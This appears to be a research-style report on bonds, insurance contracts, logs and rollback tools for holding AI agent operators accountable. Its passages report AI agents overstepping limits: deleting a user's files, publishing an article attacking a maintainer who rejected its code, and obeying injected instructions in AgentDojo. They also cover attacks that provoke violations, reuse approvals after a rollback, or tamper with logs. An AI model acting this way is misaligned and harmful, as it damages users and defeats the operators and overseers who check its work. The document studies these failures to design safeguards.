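The closest thing to field experience comes from Polymarket, which uses UMA to settle bets on real events. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers up to the end of November 2025, or about 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports disputes on about 1.5% of UMA proposals, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) reports them on under 1% of settled markets.

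Few disputes could mean that most answers were right or that few people checked them. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 disputes that reached a vote and found that voters ruled 54% of the proposed answers premature. Polymarket's questions also concern public events, and traders who would lose money on a wrong answer have a reason to dispute it. With a private database, hardly anyone outside the two companies could tell whether a customer lost 400 rows or 4,000.

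### Votes and arbitrators

On UMA, a dispute can end in a vote by holders of its digital token. On Polymarket, the first dispute usually restarts the question, and a second leads to this vote. Nechepurenko found that the median time from the second dispute to settlement was 67 to 90 hours, depending on the software version.

The vote can be wrong even when the facts are public. In March 2025, a Polymarket question with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Someone proposed "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. Another participant challenged it, but the final answer was still "Yes." Liu and colleagues point out that when a vote is final, anyone who controls it controls what counts as correct. They argue that gaining control should require risking more money than a false result would bring in. *Unravelling the Probabilistic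 Forest* (2025), a study of Polymarket trading, also notes that large token holders can influence the results.

Recourse sends claims that need judgment to an arbitrator. Its design uses Kleros, a service that selects jurors partly by how much they have staked. Nethermind's *Bonding requirements for operating the courts* describes how such services divide court fees among the jurors who voted with the majority. Paying jurors for agreeing with each other usually favours the truth when the evidence is clear, but when it is unclear, a juror may earn more by guessing how the others will vote.

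*Implementing an Arbitrable*, which explains the ERC-792 standard for connecting contracts to arbitrators, gives an example in which a party that doesn't deposit the arbitration fee in time loses by default, before any juror sees the case. If both parties pay, the winner gets the fee back. This discourages frivolous disputes, but a customer with a good claim who can't afford the fee could also lose by default. If the jurors favour neither side in an escrow case, Kleros splits the escrowed money and the reimbursed fees equally.

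Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on these fee rules to discourage malicious challenges but didn't verify them independently. They used a stand-in arbitrator on the test network because Kleros doesn't operate there. In their simulation of collusion, challengers captured the dispute vote half the time, and Recourse wrongly rejected 58% of claims. Nobody has tested how human jurors would decide a disputed database repair.

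### Checking a rule against the log

Verifiable agent insurance avoids most of this by deciding only whether the agent broke a rule that a program can check. The operator registers the rule before the session, for example "no destructive action without permission." A user who thinks the agent broke it files a claim with a deposit and, if possible, the latest signed checkpoint of the log. The operator then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier.

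The verifier checks that the log matches its checkpoints and runs the registered program on it. If the program finds a breach, the user gets the deposit back and the fixed payout. Otherwise the operator keeps the user's deposit. The same log and settings always produce the same answer. The user doesn't have to prove any loss, so the payout may be far more or far less than the damage.

Hua and colleagues used three benchmarks to measure how many violations the program would find. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. τ³-bench has agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and ClawsBench gives them office tasks. The researchers first used the benchmarks' normal records. They then changed the software around the agents in τ³-bench and ClawsBench to record more information in a fixed format. In τ³-bench, this included the customer's approval of each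 change.

| Benchmark | Violations found, original records | Violations found, structured records | False alarms, original records | False alarms, structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 399 of 427 | 399 of 427 (unchanged) | 16 of 194 | 16 of 194 (unchanged) |
| τ³-bench | 49 of 274 | 164 of 274 | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 451 of 709 (63.6%) | 566 of 709 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

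Detection rates are out of the 709 runs with a violation, and false-positive rates are out of the 298 runs without one. The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of benchmarks. AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violations, and its attacks are relatively easy to catch because they often involve sending money or data to an address that isn't on a list. On τ³-bench, which looks more like ordinary customer service, the program found only 18% of violations using the original records and 60% using the structured ones.

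Most of the improvement on τ³-bench came from recording approvals. A program can't reliably tell whether "that sounds fine, go ahead" covers a particular change to a booking, but it can check a record that links the approval to the exact tool call. Many of the remaining misses involved statements to the customer. In 81 of the missed runs, the program would have had to determine whether the information the agent gave the customer came from the customer or from a tool.

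The labels behind these rates are uncertain too. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three language models decided by majority vote whether each run contained a violation. Two people then checked 30 runs from each benchmark and settled their disagreements. The models' majority label matched theirs on 27 runs from τ³-bench and 24 from ClawsBench. In the ClawsBench sample, the people found five violations, and the models caught only one of them. The people judged one of the "false alarms" on ClawsBench to be a real violation.

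A user who correctly reports a violation that the program can't see loses the deposit. In the live tests, the deposit equaled the payout, so filing a claim would make sense only if the user had a better than even chance of winning. With the original τ³-bench records, a user who had witnessed a real violation would have had roughly an 18% chance.

### When violations are rare

Of the benchmark runs, 70% contained a violation. A working agent should break its rules much less often, which makes false alarms matter more. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 sessions and breaks a rule in 1% of them. If the verifier checked every session using structured records, the results would be roughly as follows.

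| | Sessions | Program reports a violation |
|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 100 | 80 |
| Without a violation | 9,900 | 730 |

Only about one report in ten would be correct. At 0.1 ether per payout, the operator would pay 8 ether for real violations and 73 ether for false alarms.

But the verifier checks only sessions in which someone files a claim. Suppose users file claims for half the violations and for 1% of the clean sessions. That makes 50 valid claims and 99 mistaken ones. The verifier upholds about 40 of the valid claims and seven of the mistaken ones, so about 85% of payouts go to valid claims. The true figure would probably be higher, because each claim concerns one rule, while the benchmark counted a false alarm if any rule produced one.

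This improvement disappears if users learn what sets off a false alarm. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gives her address in the chat. The program reports a violation because her address isn't on the approved list. A user who noticed this could repeat the request in new sessions and file a claim each time, and the deposit wouldn't discourage him because he would already know that the program would report a violation.

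### Rules that need judgment

Hua and colleagues leave out rules that a program can't decide. They discuss an agent that published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A log could prove that the agent published the article but not that the article was defamatory. Recourse could send a disagreement about a covered loss to an arbitrator, but it excludes damage to reputation.

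Even a rule that looks objective may need interpretation. In one τ³-bench run, a customer moved five bookings from business class to economy, which includes fewer free bags. The program required the extra bags to become paid ones, but the airline's policy didn't say what should happen to bags already on a booking. In a ClawsBench run, a user named a file and asked the agent to share it with someone outside the company. The agent shared it without opening it, and the program reported a breach of a rule about reading documents before sharing them. Ambiguous rules caused 7 of the 22 false alarms, and information that existed only in free text caused the other 15.

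General-purpose tools are also hard to police. In July 2026, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol ran a command that deleted files from a user's home directory, after filling in the wrong location for the directory. The program can check whether the user approved that exact command, but the command alone doesn't show which files it will delete or whether the user understood the consequences of approving it.

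### Provoked violations

A fixed payout gives users a reason to make an agent misbehave. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever a user tells it. An operator would then pay people to find weaknesses, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. But those companies can fix a flaw before paying for it again, whereas a user of this system can collect repeated payouts for the same trick until the operator notices.

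Suppose a user's trick works on an agent in one session out of twenty. The user files a claim only when it has worked, so the deposit is hardly at risk, and ten successes empty a reserve of 1 ether. The limit of one payout per rule in each session doesn't help if the user can keep opening new sessions. Attacks on agents can succeed fairly often. AgentDojo has 949 combinations of task and attack, and 266 attacks succeeded against one of the two models tested.

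Recourse reduces a customer's incentive to provoke a loss by paying only for what remains lost after repair. But a price per row covers junk at the same rate as valuable data, so a customer could fill a table with worthless rows and then provoke the agent to delete them. The contract would have to limit which rows count.

An operator that knows how to provoke its own agent into misbehaving can also abuse the system by posing as a customer and claiming its own reserve before the real victims file. The contract pays in filing order, so these claims can't take money already set aside for earlier ones, but they can leave later claimants with nothing. Hua and colleagues call this a one-shot attack because anyone can see the empty reserve, which damages the operator's reputation. That damage may not deter an operator that plans to leave the business.

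### Trusting the verifier

The program's answer is predictable, but the system still relies on the verifier to run the program honestly. A verifier that colluded with the operator could report no breach when the log contained one, and a verifier that colluded with a user could empty the reserve. If the verifier does nothing, the user can withdraw the claim after ten days and recover the deposit, but gets no payout.

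Hua and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a version that replaces the trusted verifier with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a computation was correct without revealing its input. The operator could then prove the result without showing a private log to anyone. However, an incomplete log would still produce a wrong result with a valid proof.

### When the evidence is missing

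An operator that doesn't produce a matching log within the three days loses the claim. It also loses if the registered program is missing or crashes during the check.

The researchers tested the whole procedure with 16 claims on a live blockchain, playing both operator and user. The first 14 came out as intended. In the other two, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder, and the operator deleted the log entry recording this before committing the log to the blockchain. The user lost the claim in which they had no signed checkpoint, because the remaining log looked clean, but won the one in which they had kept a checkpoint, because the log no longer matched it.

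An operator might instead carry out an action and never sign an entry for it. To prevent this, the recording software signs a notice of each tool call and waits for the user's software to store it before running the call. If the entry is later missing, the user can show from the notice that it should exist.

Under a rule this strict, a payout doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved. Entries still in memory can be lost if the operator's machine crashes, and an operator whose log is offline for three days loses the claim even if the agent did nothing wrong. An attacker who could disable the log store could therefore file claims and win them. When a receipt is missing, Recourse instead freezes the bond and sends the claim to arbitration or applies the contract's default. That is fairer to an operator with a broken server, but it also gives an operator that destroyed the evidence a chance to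 argue its case.

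## Correcting mistakes in actions, records and penalties

Correcting a penalty is different from correcting an action or a record. An operator whose log server is offline for three days can lose its bond even though its agent did nothing wrong. Returning the bond would correct the penalty. Restoring a database that an agent deleted corrects the action, and fixing a log entry that gives the wrong number of deleted rows corrects the record.

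A mechanism can make one kind of mistake hard to correct and leave the others easy to correct. An append-only log keeps the entry for a deletion, but an engineer can still restore the data. A smart contract can irreversibly pay out a bond an hour before an engineer discovers that no data was missing.

### Undoing an action

The simplest repair is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the data, but this also reverses changes that nobody wanted to undo. In the Recourse example, the customer loses 400 rows added after the snapshot and gets back 50 rows that the agent was right to delete. Old data can also be gone by the time it is needed. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 14 permitted but damaging actions on a code repository. The repository's own history was enough to recover the work in eight cases, but in the other six a routine clean-up had already removed the old data.

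A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. It doesn't undo changes made after the original action, but someone has to write one for each type of action, and it may not fully reverse the original. For example, a hotel may refund a booking but keep a cancellation fee.

Neither method can recall an email. For that, the operator has to delay the action until the rest of the task has succeeded.

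*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) combines compensation with delay. Suppose an agent reserves a hotel, a car and a flight, then emails the traveller a confirmation. The reservations go through at once, because the agent needs real confirmations to continue. The software holds the email and reports to the agent that it is queued. If the flight reservation fails, the software cancels the other reservations, starting with the latest in case it depended on an earlier one, and discards the email. If everything succeeds, the software sends the email once no earlier task can still change the same reservations.

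To test the delay, the researchers made tasks fail in five different ways, 100 times each, and counted the messages that went out anyway.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Returning to a saved state and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the message tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's result of zero once the researchers had set them up for the message tool, so the result is due more to the delay than to Atomix itself. The last row shows a risk for operators, because Atomix relies on someone having labelled each tool correctly.

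In a second test, on simulated customer service, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of tasks without leaving any damage, while most alternatives did so for between 0% and 7%. Returning to a saved state and retrying reached 53%, which is not meaningfully different from Atomix's result with only 30 tasks.

These tests involved failures that software can detect, such as a tool crashing. If an agent deletes the wrong customer's rows and nothing reports an error, Atomix will treat the task as a success unless the operator has added its own check. If an agent sends two emails and the second fails, Atomix can't recall the first. Other people may also see a reservation and act on it before Atomix cancels it.

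### Why repair should come before payout

In the Recourse example, the agent wrongly deleted 4,950 rows. At $0.50 per row, an immediate payout would be $2,475, but the contract caps it at $1,000. After the repair, the customer is missing only 400 rows, and the payout is $380, including compensation for the outage. Paying before the repair would therefore give the customer $620 too much. The operator would also have less reason to repair anything, since it would already have lost the money. And the claim would have to go to arbitration, because there would be no recovery receipt to support the amount.

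The repair needs a deadline, or the operator could avoid paying by never finishing it. The repair program can also cause damage, for instance by overwriting good data. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore allow an action only if the contract covers the side effects of its repair.

### When going back repeats the action

Many agent frameworks let an operator return an agent to an earlier saved state, called a checkpoint, and try again. (A log's signed hash is also called a checkpoint, but the two are unrelated.) *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows that restoring a saved state can repeat the action the operator wanted to correct.

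In one example, an agent sends $500 to Bob and attaches a random reference number. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes. The framework restores the agent to its state before the payment, so the agent has no memory of paying. It pays again with a new reference number. The bank uses these numbers to catch duplicates, so it treats the second payment as new, and Bob ends up with $1,000.

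An ordinary program would have resent exactly the same request, and the bank would have caught the duplicate, but a language model may write a slightly different request each time.

The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and the coding tool Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

A restore can also let an agent reuse an approval. For example, an employee could get a manager's permission to delete Alice's data, have the agent delete it, then restore the agent to the moment after the approval and direct it to delete Bob's data instead. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used approvals.

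Zheng and colleagues also found user reports or warnings of similar problems for all 12 agent frameworks they examined. Google warns in its framework's documentation that rewinding an agent can't undo effects outside it.

The researchers propose recording irreversible actions somewhere that a restore doesn't reach. When a restored agent makes a call, a second language model compares it with that record. If the call is the same payment with a new reference number, the agent receives the earlier reply and no money moves. If the payment is different, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The researchers haven't built this, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be tricked. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends the idea with a machine-checked specification, measures five frameworks against it, and provides a repair for the component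 that saves and restores an agent's state.

For the same reason, an operator should store its log and bond accounts where rewinding the agent can't change them. If the log were rewound too, it would lose its record of the first payment, but Bob would still have the money.

### Correcting a record with a new entry

Suppose entry 2 wrongly records 12 deleted rows instead of 1,200, as in the earlier example of the faulty tool, and a checkpoint already covers that entry. Bookkeepers handle this kind of error by adding a new entry that cancels or corrects the wrong one and leaving both visible.

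An operator can do the same by adding entry 5, which identifies entry 2 by its hash, gives the correct number, names whoever made the correction and points to the evidence. The customer's old checkpoint still matches, because the first four entries haven't changed.

The correction is only the operator's later account, though. An operator facing a claim could enter a false correction that changes 1,200 to 12. The log at least preserves the order of events, and a correction made before anyone complained deserves more trust than one made the day after a complaint.

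Programs that read the log also need a rule for handling corrections. If a verifier reads only entry 2, it still gets the wrong number, but if it always uses the latest figure, the operator can improve its case by adding entries.

### What US regulators changed in 2022

From 1997, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required stockbrokers who kept electronic records to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). In 2022, the SEC amended the rule so that brokers may instead use a system that allows changes, as long as it can re-create the original of any record that someone modifies or deletes. The system must keep a time-stamped audit trail showing each change and, where applicable, who made it.

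One reason was that the 1997 rule was outdated, because the SEC had wanted it to be neutral about technology but had written it with optical disks in mind. The other was that unalterable copies had turned out to be of little use. A broker's working data changes constantly, so firms kept one set of records for business and a second, unalterable set only for regulators. According to the law firm Davis Polk, brokers usually answered even regulators' requests from the business set, unless a regulator specified otherwise.

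An operator could make the same mistake by paying for a permanent log that nobody reads, while its staff and customers rely on an ordinary dashboard.

Only final records need an audit trail. A broker needs one for its daily list of trades, for example, but not for every update to that list during the day, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). Brokers can also keep using WORM storage. Another law firm, Goodwin (2022), expected that some brokers that switched to audit trails would have to run both systems for several years, until they no longer had to keep the old records.

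The comparison with AI agents is limited because the SEC can inspect the audit trail a broker keeps and punish the broker for falsifying it. An operator's customer has no such power, so someone other than the operator would need to hold checkpoints of the operator's trail.

### The right to erasure

A correcting entry leaves the wrong entry visible, which is a problem when the wrong entry contains personal data. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require a company to erase data about them in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it. The exceptions include data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. An operator can therefore often keep entries relevant to an open dispute, but it can't keep every entry forever in case a dispute arises later.

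In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. Under the guidelines, a company can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, or assume that it may keep personal data for as long as the blockchain exists. The EDPB generally advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, and recommends other tools where a company doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

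Some respondents to the draft argued that a blockchain's permanence should take priority over the GDPR. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) treated this as a misreading of the law. It also declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

The EDPB accepts that a later transaction cancelling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy a person's right to have data corrected, even though the first transaction stays visible. If the correction requires erasure, the company has to make the data on the blockchain impossible to link to the person. How well that works depends on what the company published there.

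| Published on the blockchain | What the company destroys | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A plain hash | The original data | A hash that anyone can test guesses against |
| A hash made with a secret key or long random value | The data and the key or random value | A hash that nobody should be able to link to the data, unless the secret leaked or the method fails |
| Encrypted data | The key | All the data in scrambled form, readable if the key leaked or someone later breaks the encryption |
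| A "perfectly hiding" commitment | The data and the secret value used to check it | A value that reveals nothing about the data |

A plain hash protects personal data poorly because the data is often easy to guess. For example, a computer can hash every possible phone number in a country and look for a match. Adding a long random value to each number before hashing prevents this, provided the random value stays secret. A commitment is a related method that lets a company lock in a value now and reveal it later. The GDPR applies to the underlying data until the company deletes it, and the EDPB regards hashes and encrypted data as personal data too.

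For the agent logs described earlier, the operator publishes only a Merkle root, so anyone testing a guess about one entry also needs some of the other hashes. But the operator reveals such hashes whenever it proves that an entry is in the log, so including a random value in each entry is still worthwhile.

Destroying a key may not be enough to erase a record. With the Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one entry's key would erase nothing if the operator kept the batch key. The operator would also have to delete the encrypted entry, and even then the tool's name and the time of the call would remain in the chain.

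Erasing log entries can also make a dispute unfair. Under verifiable agent insurance, an operator that can't produce a matching log loses the claim, so a customer could demand erasure and then file a claim. An operator could delete damaging entries and say privacy law required it. A deadline for claims would help with both problems if the operator kept each entry until the deadline had passed and any open claim was resolved, then deleted the personal data and logged the deletion.

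### Returning a forfeited bond

Once a smart contract has sent a bond to a claimant, usually only the claimant can send it back. An operator that wants it returned may have to go to court, possibly against someone it can't identify. An appeal is therefore much more useful before the money moves. After the first finding, the contract could freeze the payout for two weeks while the operator submits the log that its broken server failed to deliver. Someone other than the first verifier would then review the claim.

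The customer has to wait longer for the money, and a guilty operator may appeal only to gain time. A loser-pays fee would discourage this but, as in arbitration, would disadvantage honest parties who are short of cash.

Partial forfeiture reduces the cost of a mistake. If the operator in the Recourse example accepts the 90-minute outage but disputes the 400 lost rows, the contract could pay the $180 for the outage at once and hold back the other $200. The parties could also agree on a smaller forfeiture for a missing log than for a proven breach, but it must be large enough to discourage the operator from deleting the log to avoid the full penalty.

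Ethereum instead bases its penalties on how many validators break the rules at about the same time. A validator that breaks them alone loses a small part of its deposit, but validators lose much more when many do, because an isolated breach is probably an honest error while simultaneous breaches may be an attack. This rule would suit AI agents badly, because a shared fault can make many of them fail together without anyone intending it.

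A payout cap limits how much an operator can lose to a mistaken finding. If someone found a way to trigger false alarms, a monthly limit would keep them from emptying the bond before anyone noticed. But caps limit the losses of guilty operators just as much.

EU law may require a way to appeal. The EDPB notes that executing a smart contract can count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The person affected must then be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, even if the contract has already run. Article 22 protects individuals, so it might help a freelance operator or a consumer but not a company.

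### The DAO fork

If a contract has no appeal process, the only technical remedy may be to change the blockchain. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 after a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract and had raised ether worth about $150 million.

The contract paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the member's balance. In June 2016 an attacker exploited this by repeatedly requesting another withdrawal before the first had finished, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules locked the stolen ether for several weeks. On 20 July, before the lock ended, most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract from which The DAO's members could reclaim their money.

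Supporters could point out that the members hadn't meant to give their money away. The ether was also still locked, so reversing the theft took nothing from an innocent third party. Opponents replied that the members had agreed to be bound by the code, and that the attacker had done only what the code allowed. They also feared that once the network had changed balances, governments or well-connected investors who had lost money would press it to do so again. In an informal vote before the fork, with votes weighted by ether, about 87% were in favor, but the owners of most ether didn't vote.

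Some users refused to switch and kept the original blockchain running. It still exists as Ethereum Classic, and the attacker kept the ether there. The fork changed who owned the money, but both blockchains still have the same record of the theft.

Such rescues did not become routine. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled code shared by many digital wallets from the company Parity, which froze more than 500,000 ether. Ethereum's users never adopted a proposal to release the ether.

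An operator that wrongly loses a $1,000 bond has no chance of getting a whole network to change its software to reverse the loss. If the parties want someone to be able to overrule a finding, they have to write that power into the contract beforehand. They can limit the power to frozen payouts and a fixed period, which requires much less trust than letting an administrator replace the whole contract.

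### How long a bad record should last

Even a correct finding becomes less informative with age. An operator that lost a bond three years ago may have since changed its model, tools and staff. Economists have studied a similar problem in consumer credit, because US law requires credit bureaus to remove a personal bankruptcy from credit reports after ten years.

In "What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?" (2004), David Musto found that once the bankruptcy record disappeared after ten years, people's credit scores rose and they obtained more credit cards with higher total limits. In the longer run, they had lower scores and fell behind on payments more often than the full information would have predicted. The old record was still useful to lenders, who overestimated some borrowers' creditworthiness without it.

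Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi showed in "Bankruptcy: Is It Enough to Forgive or Must We Also Forget?" (2015) that forgetting defaults can still be worthwhile. In their model, a borrower with a visible default may be unable to borrow again and so has no reputation left to protect. If lenders sometimes can't see the default, the borrower gets another chance and a reason to work hard to keep it. But borrowers who expect lenders to forget a default also have less reason to avoid one. Forgetting helps only when the first effect is stronger. Elul and Gottardi argue that regulation has to require forgetting, since lenders won't choose to ignore useful information.

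By the same reasoning, a marketplace for AI agents has some grounds for letting old forfeitures expire. An operator that can never recover from a forfeiture has a strong reason to abandon its name and start again. If a forfeiture counted for only two years, the operator might prefer to keep its name and improve.

Bankruptcy is only a loose analogy, however. A bankrupt person remains the same borrower, while an operator can replace its model overnight, which could make a two-year-old record nearly useless. Compassion is also a stronger reason to give a fresh start to a person than to a company. Credit bureaus can delete a bankruptcy from their reports, but anyone can copy the record of a forfeiture from a public blockchain. A marketplace could stop counting the forfeiture in its scores, but other people could still see and use it. Two years is only an illustration, since the right period would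 depend on how well old breaches predict new ones.

When an appeal against a forfeiture succeeds, the marketplace should immediately remove the penalty from the operator's score and add an entry to the record showing that the finding was overturned.

### Weighing prevented misconduct against wrongful forfeitures

Appeals return money to innocent operators, but they also let some guilty ones keep theirs, which weakens deterrence. An invented example shows how these two effects might balance.

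Suppose a marketplace handles 10,000 jobs a year. In 200 of them, the operator could profit by breaking a rule, and the possible profits are spread evenly between $0 and $2,450. Without a bond, operators break the rule in all 200. Each breach destroys $2,000 of value, not counting what the operator gains at the customer's expense.

Now suppose every job carries a $3,000 bond. A guilty operator loses it 50% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time. Breaking the rule therefore raises the chance of losing the bond by 49 percentage points, an expected cost of $1,470. That is more than the possible profit from breaking it in 60% of the 200 jobs, so the bond prevents 120 breaches.

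Suppose every operator that loses a bond appeals, and each appeal costs everyone involved a total of $300. Appeals overturn 80% of wrongful forfeitures and, by mistake, 10% of correct ones. This lowers the chance of losing the bond to 45% for a guilty operator and 0.2% for an innocent one. The expected cost of a breach falls to $1,344, and the bond prevents about 110 breaches instead of 120.

Finally, suppose each wrongful forfeiture destroys $1,000 of useful work, because the operator has to turn down jobs until it can afford another deposit.

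| | Bond without appeal | Bond with appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches prevented | 120 | 110 |
| Damage prevented | $240,000 | $220,000 |
| Wrongful forfeitures | 99 | 20 |
| Paid by innocent operators to claimants | $297,000 | $60,000 |
| Useful work lost | $99,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of appeals | None | $43,200 |
| Net gain | $141,000 | $156,800 |

The net gain leaves out the $297,000 that innocent operators pay to claimants, because the claimants gain what the operators lose. Counting this transfer as a loss would wrongly make the bond without an appeal seem to do more harm than good. The transfer is still unfair to the operators, and it gives customers a reason to make false claims. Operators will also probably raise their prices to cover the expected cost of wrongful forfeitures, which is about $30 per job without an appeal and $6 with one.

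The bond with an appeal does slightly better in this example than the bond without one. The bond without an appeal would do better if each appeal cost more than about $410, or if a wrongful forfeiture destroyed less than $800 of useful work. The example leaves out the cost of tying up $3,000 for every job.

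## What the mechanisms cost an operator

Besides tying up money in a deposit, an operator has to pay blockchain fees, store logs, write repair programs and spend staff time on claims. Researchers have measured the fees and delays on prototypes. But no operator appears to have published accounts for a scheme like this, so any estimate of the larger costs rests on assumptions.

### Blockchain fees and delays

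Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that settling an undisputed claim under Recourse costs $278 on Base, a network that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. That is a lot for a contract that pays at most $1,000. Base measures the computing work in a transaction in units called gas and prices each unit in gwei, or billionths of an ether. The claim used about 1.854 million gas, and the researchers assumed a gas price of 50 gwei and an ether price of $3,000:

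1,854,000 × 50 × 0.000000001 × $3,000 = $278

The researchers assumed far too high a gas price. According to Base's *Configuration Changelog*, the minimum has been 0.005 gwei since 19 February 2026, a ten-thousandth of their figure. At that price the claim costs about 2.8 cents. Users pay more when the network is busy, but Hua and colleagues paid close to the minimum when they tested verifiable agent insurance on Base. Filing a claim took 303,000 to 357,000 gas and cost an average of 1.84 millionths of an ether (about half a cent), or 0.005 to 0.006 gwei per unit of gas. The verdict cost another 0.2 cents.

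The $278 also includes $87 for registering the contract, which the operator does only once, but not arbitrators' fees or the charge for storing data on Ethereum. Fees may rise, and Base raised its minimum fee 25-fold between December 2025 and February 2026. But even at a hundred times the current minimum, the claim would cost less than $3.

Logging is cheap too. Hua and colleagues connected their recorder to two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran short sessions of 20 file writes. Posting a checkpoint after every 10 records or 30 seconds cost about 0.5 cents per session with Hermes and 0.4 cents with OpenClaw. Posting only one at the end cost 0.09 cents with either. With Hermes, the more frequent checkpoints reduced the longest wait before a record was protected from an average of 47 seconds to 34. The difference would be much larger in a session lasting several hours.

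Recording with signed checkpoints for the user added about 80 milliseconds to each write in Hermes and 60 in OpenClaw. Few users would notice this delay, because OpenClaw took 3.8 seconds per tool call in benchmark runs, including the time the model spent generating text. However, everything in the timing test ran locally. The agent has to wait for the user's software before each call, so a slow connection would add to the delay.

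### A year's account

Suppose an operator's agent runs 10,000 sessions a year with 20 tool calls in each, or 200,000 actions. The operator has five open bonds totaling $87,500, in the amounts Bindschaedler and colleagues chose for their five sample contracts. The bonds range from $5,000 for overwriting a code repository's history to $50,000 for changing a database's structure.

Customers file 40 claims. Thirty are valid and pay out an average of $380, the amount in the earlier deleted-rows example. The other ten are unfounded, but two of them succeed and pay out $1,000 each. All these numbers are assumptions, as is the staff rate of $100 an hour.

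| Item | Calculation | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked capital | $87,500 at 8% | $7,000 | Sample bonds, assumed rate |
| Fees for claims | 40 claims and five registrations | $1 | Measured gas at Base's minimum price |
| Fees for log checkpoints | 10,000 sessions at 0.5 cents | $51 | Measured |
| Storage | Logs and database snapshots | $600 | Assumed |
| Integration | 200 hours, spread over four years | $5,000 | Assumed |
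| Upkeep | 50 hours | $5,000 | Assumed |
| Checking claims | Two hours for each of 40 claims | $8,000 | Assumed |
| Disputes | Ten at $300 | $3,000 | Assumed |
| Wrongful payouts | Two at $1,000 | $2,000 | Assumed |
| Total before valid claims | | $30,652 | |
| Valid claims | 30 at $380 | $11,400 | Assumed |
| Total | | $42,052 | |

Staff time accounts for $18,000, nearly three fifths of the total before valid claims. The fees for claims and registrations add little to the total at the actual gas price, but at 50 gwei they would have been about $8,100, the second-largest item in the table.

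The operator spends about $2.70 running the scheme for every dollar it pays on a valid claim. An ordinary refund policy would be cheaper, though the operator would still have to check complaints. The extra spending makes sense only if the bonds bring in customers or prevent enough failures. Excluding payouts on valid claims, the scheme costs about $3 per session, which an operator could add to the price of a $200 database migration but not to a session that sells for $1.

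Integration effort depends heavily on the design. Hua and colleagues wrote about 3,150 lines of shared code that other operators can reuse. Connecting it to Hermes took another 217 lines, plus 180 added to Hermes itself, and OpenClaw needed roughly twice as many. Recourse takes more work because each pairing of an action with a resource needs its own repair program, payout formula and evidence rules. The operator then has to keep the repair program working, protect the signing keys and retain the evidence until every deadline has passed. If it neglects these tasks, more claims will go to arbitration.

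Operators also can't get their money back quickly. Under verifiable agent insurance, an operator that withdraws a promise must wait 30 days to take out the rest of the reserve, or longer if a claim is still open. Hua and colleagues suggest that restaking, which lets one deposit back several obligations, could make better use of the money, but a loss on one obligation would then leave less for the others.

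### Lawsuits, privacy and refused work

A detailed log can help the other side in a lawsuit. In US civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant records from the other, and a court may penalise a company that destroys them once it expects to be sued. Suppose a customer sues over a deleted table, and the log shows that a guardrail had flagged the same command in 40 earlier sessions. With poorer records, the operator might have been able to say it didn't know about the problem. A detailed log could also clear an operator whose agent did nothing wrong.

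Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026), a press release about a whitepaper written with the law firm Reed Smith, similarly argues that when companies use AI to investigate workplace accidents, AI creates more records and makes them easier to trace, so the companies' internal analysis becomes more visible in court. The release cites *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 case in which a federal judge held that attorney-client privilege didn't protect certain AI chats. The judge's reasoning suggested that privilege might protect work with AI under a lawyer's direction. An agent's routine log has an even weaker claim to protection, since nobody creates it to get legal advice.

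Claims also expose information about customers and the business. Under verifiable agent insurance, the verifier receives the full record of a disputed session, which may contain a customer's messages and files. The rule's settings may also reveal the operator's approved merchants or payment limits. Even without a claim, the operator publicly registers every session on the blockchain with the user's payout address, so a competitor could count sessions and perhaps recognise customers who reuse an address. Privacy law may later require the operator to erase some of the logs, which adds to the upkeep.

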